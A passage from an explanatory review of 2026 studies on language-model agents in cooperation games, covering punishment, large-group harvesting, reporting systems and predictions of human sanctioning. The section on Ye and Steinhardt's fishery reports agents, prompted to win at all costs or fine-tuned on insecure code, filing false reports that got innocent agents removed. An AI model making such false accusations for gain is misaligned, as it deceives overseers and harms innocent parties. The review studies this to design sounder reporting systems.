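| Study | Punisher loses / target loses | Language-model agents without punishment? | Could agents punish non-punishers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | 1 / 3 or 6, or the model's choice | No | Yes, on instruction |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 1 / 3 | Only where agents chose it | No |
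| Gupta and colleagues | 0 / 10 in the parameter list | No | No |
| Teo | 1 / 3 | Yes | No |

The only controlled comparison is therefore the one that found no benefit.

Its prompts may explain why. The message used to request an agent's contribution, printed in Teo's appendix, describes the pot, the others' past contributions and the agent's past earnings, but doesn't mention punishment. If the punishment runs used the same message, a free rider could at most have noticed an unexplained drop in its earnings, so the threat of a penalty couldn't have deterred it. By contrast, Warnakulasuriya's reluctant cooperators had instructions to reform as soon as somebody punished them, and Guzman Piedrahita's agents read about the sanctions before they made any decisions.

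The payoffs are a less likely explanation. In both public-goods games, one token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The temptation to keep tokens was weaker in Teo's game, where an agent that kept them all gained 12, compared with about 15 in a full group of seven in the other game.

Differences between models probably matter, since Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in which cooperation rates varied 48-fold. Model size could explain whom the agents punished, since only those running on the largest Qwen model targeted low contributors. But contributions didn't rise with that model either, so size doesn't explain why punishment failed to help.

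The hardest explanation to test is that the agents are repeating results of human experiments from their training data. Both public-goods games copy well-known studies in which punishment worked, and Llama's contributions and choice of group match the human results suspiciously well. But a model that was reproducing those studies would also have punished as people did, and Llama hardly punished. Teo's agents also failed to reproduce the best-known finding of the experiment they were replaying. One test would be to change the payoffs so that the published behaviour becomes a mistake, and see whether the agents still follow it.

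### Hundreds of anonymous agents

Most of these groups are smaller than Axelrod's 20 players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached groups of 256 by asking each model for a strategy only once. The model described the strategy in words and then turned it into code, which played the game. The prompts asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group.

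In the common-pool game, agents play 20 rounds and harvest either modestly or intensively. If all of them harvest modestly, they take half the stock and it grows back completely, but if all of them harvest intensively, they take everything and the stock never recovers. A single intensive harvester reduces the next round's stock by about 16 percent in a group of 4, but by less than 1 percent in a group of 64. The harvester doubles its own take in both cases, so agents in larger groups have much less reason to hold back.

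The researchers then simulated 2,000 generations of 512 users, who copied each other's choice of model and attitude when it earned more. With groups of 4, 56 percent of users ended up with group-minded strategies, and the population achieved 91 percent of the possible welfare. With groups of 64, those figures fell to 19 and 15 percent.

Agents in the simulation by Willis and colleagues can't punish anyone. They learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they can't identify an overharvester, let alone someone who failed to punish one. The researchers conclude that large populations of AI assistants will need institutions such as reputation systems, which the researchers have not yet tested.

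### Reporting neighbours to an authority

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies agents that can report each other for breaking written rules. An agent found guilty is removed from the game and earns nothing more. The paper tests this system in a simulated social network, a contest between chatbots and a fishery.

The fishery has 4 to 20 agents. Its lake holds up to 3,000 fish and has a growth rate of 0.3, so at most 225 fish can regrow per round. Each agent may catch up to 100 fish per round. Four agents that always took the maximum would empty the lake in 13 harvests, and 20 would empty it in two. A simulation lasts 15 rounds, and in the first the agents only talk.

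Half the agents in each run were bad actors. Some ran on a version of Qwen3-Next that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, none of it about fishing. The researchers prompted others to win at all costs, and also prompted some of these to misuse the reports.

Agents give up nothing by reporting a rival, and removing one leaves more fish for everyone else. They therefore have a reason to report each other even without a metanorm, and the main danger is false accusation. When any report led to removal, agents told to win by any means filed so many false ones that most of the fishers had been removed within three rounds. The agents with the harmful training filed mostly accurate reports in the fishery, but they often accused innocent competitors in the other two settings.

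Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. The scores below are for the fishery and measure how well each method removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| What happens after a report | Harmful training | Orders to win | Orders to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is removed at once | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
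| A small language model checks it first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| As above, and a false report removes the reporter | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

In the fourth method, a reporter with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). Newcomers start at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check. One false report lowers this to 1/2, so the reporter's next accusation needs support from somebody else to trigger one. The fifth method makes each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as three and the second as six, a newcomer's reputation falls to 1/3 and then 1/6.

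No method was best everywhere, but the fifth came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. Under that method, agents lose influence if they accuse the innocent, a protection that Axelrod's metanorm lacks.

None of the five methods penalizes an agent for failing to report. The fishery's written rules include a duty to report pollution and fish kills, which comes close to a metanorm, but the simulated lake has no pollution or fish kills. Agents don't learn who reported whom, so they couldn't tell which neighbours had failed to report. Ye and Steinhardt judged the methods by who was removed rather than by how many fish were left, so their scores don't show which method would best preserve the lake.

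### Do models know how people react?

If researchers want to use such agents as stand-ins for villagers, the models should at least predict realistically how villagers treat offenders. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 871 human raters on 450 everyday violations, such as taking credit for a coworker's work. Raters and models predicted how close friends and relatives, acquaintances, and strangers would respond to each violation, and judged how they should respond.

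People expected "do nothing" in 22 percent of their answers for close friends and relatives, 38 percent for acquaintances and 60 percent for strangers. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. The models' accuracy in predicting whether anyone would respond with a sanction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.8 for close ties to 0.48 for strangers.

Rai and colleagues call these expectations metanorms, in the broad sense that cross-cultural researchers use. They did not ask how people would treat Jonas for confronting Ida or for looking away. The human answers are also predictions, and the researchers note that people may themselves overestimate how often others punish.

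The harsh predictions contrast with the mild behaviour in Guzman Piedrahita's game, where every model gave more rewards than punishments. The two studies used different models, so this only hints that a model's description of how people enforce norms may be a poor guide to what it does when enforcement lowers its own payoff.

### The price of a long run

A proper test of metanorms would let agents see who had punished whom, let them choose whether to punish non-punishers, and compare the results with a version in which they cannot do so. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a public-goods game with elected managers in which researchers can adjust how visible punishments are, which would meet the first requirement.

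Such a test would be hard to run for long enough. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per round for eight agents. At that speed, a single run of Galan and Izquierdo's million generations, with four rounds in each, would take a million hours, or 114 years. Ten or even 50 rounds are too few to show whether vengefulness slowly drifts down once everyone behaves, which is how Axelrod's norm usually collapsed. Willis and colleagues' method of having a model write its strategy as code would make much longer runs practical, but the agents could no longer reconsider their strategies when something unexpected happens.
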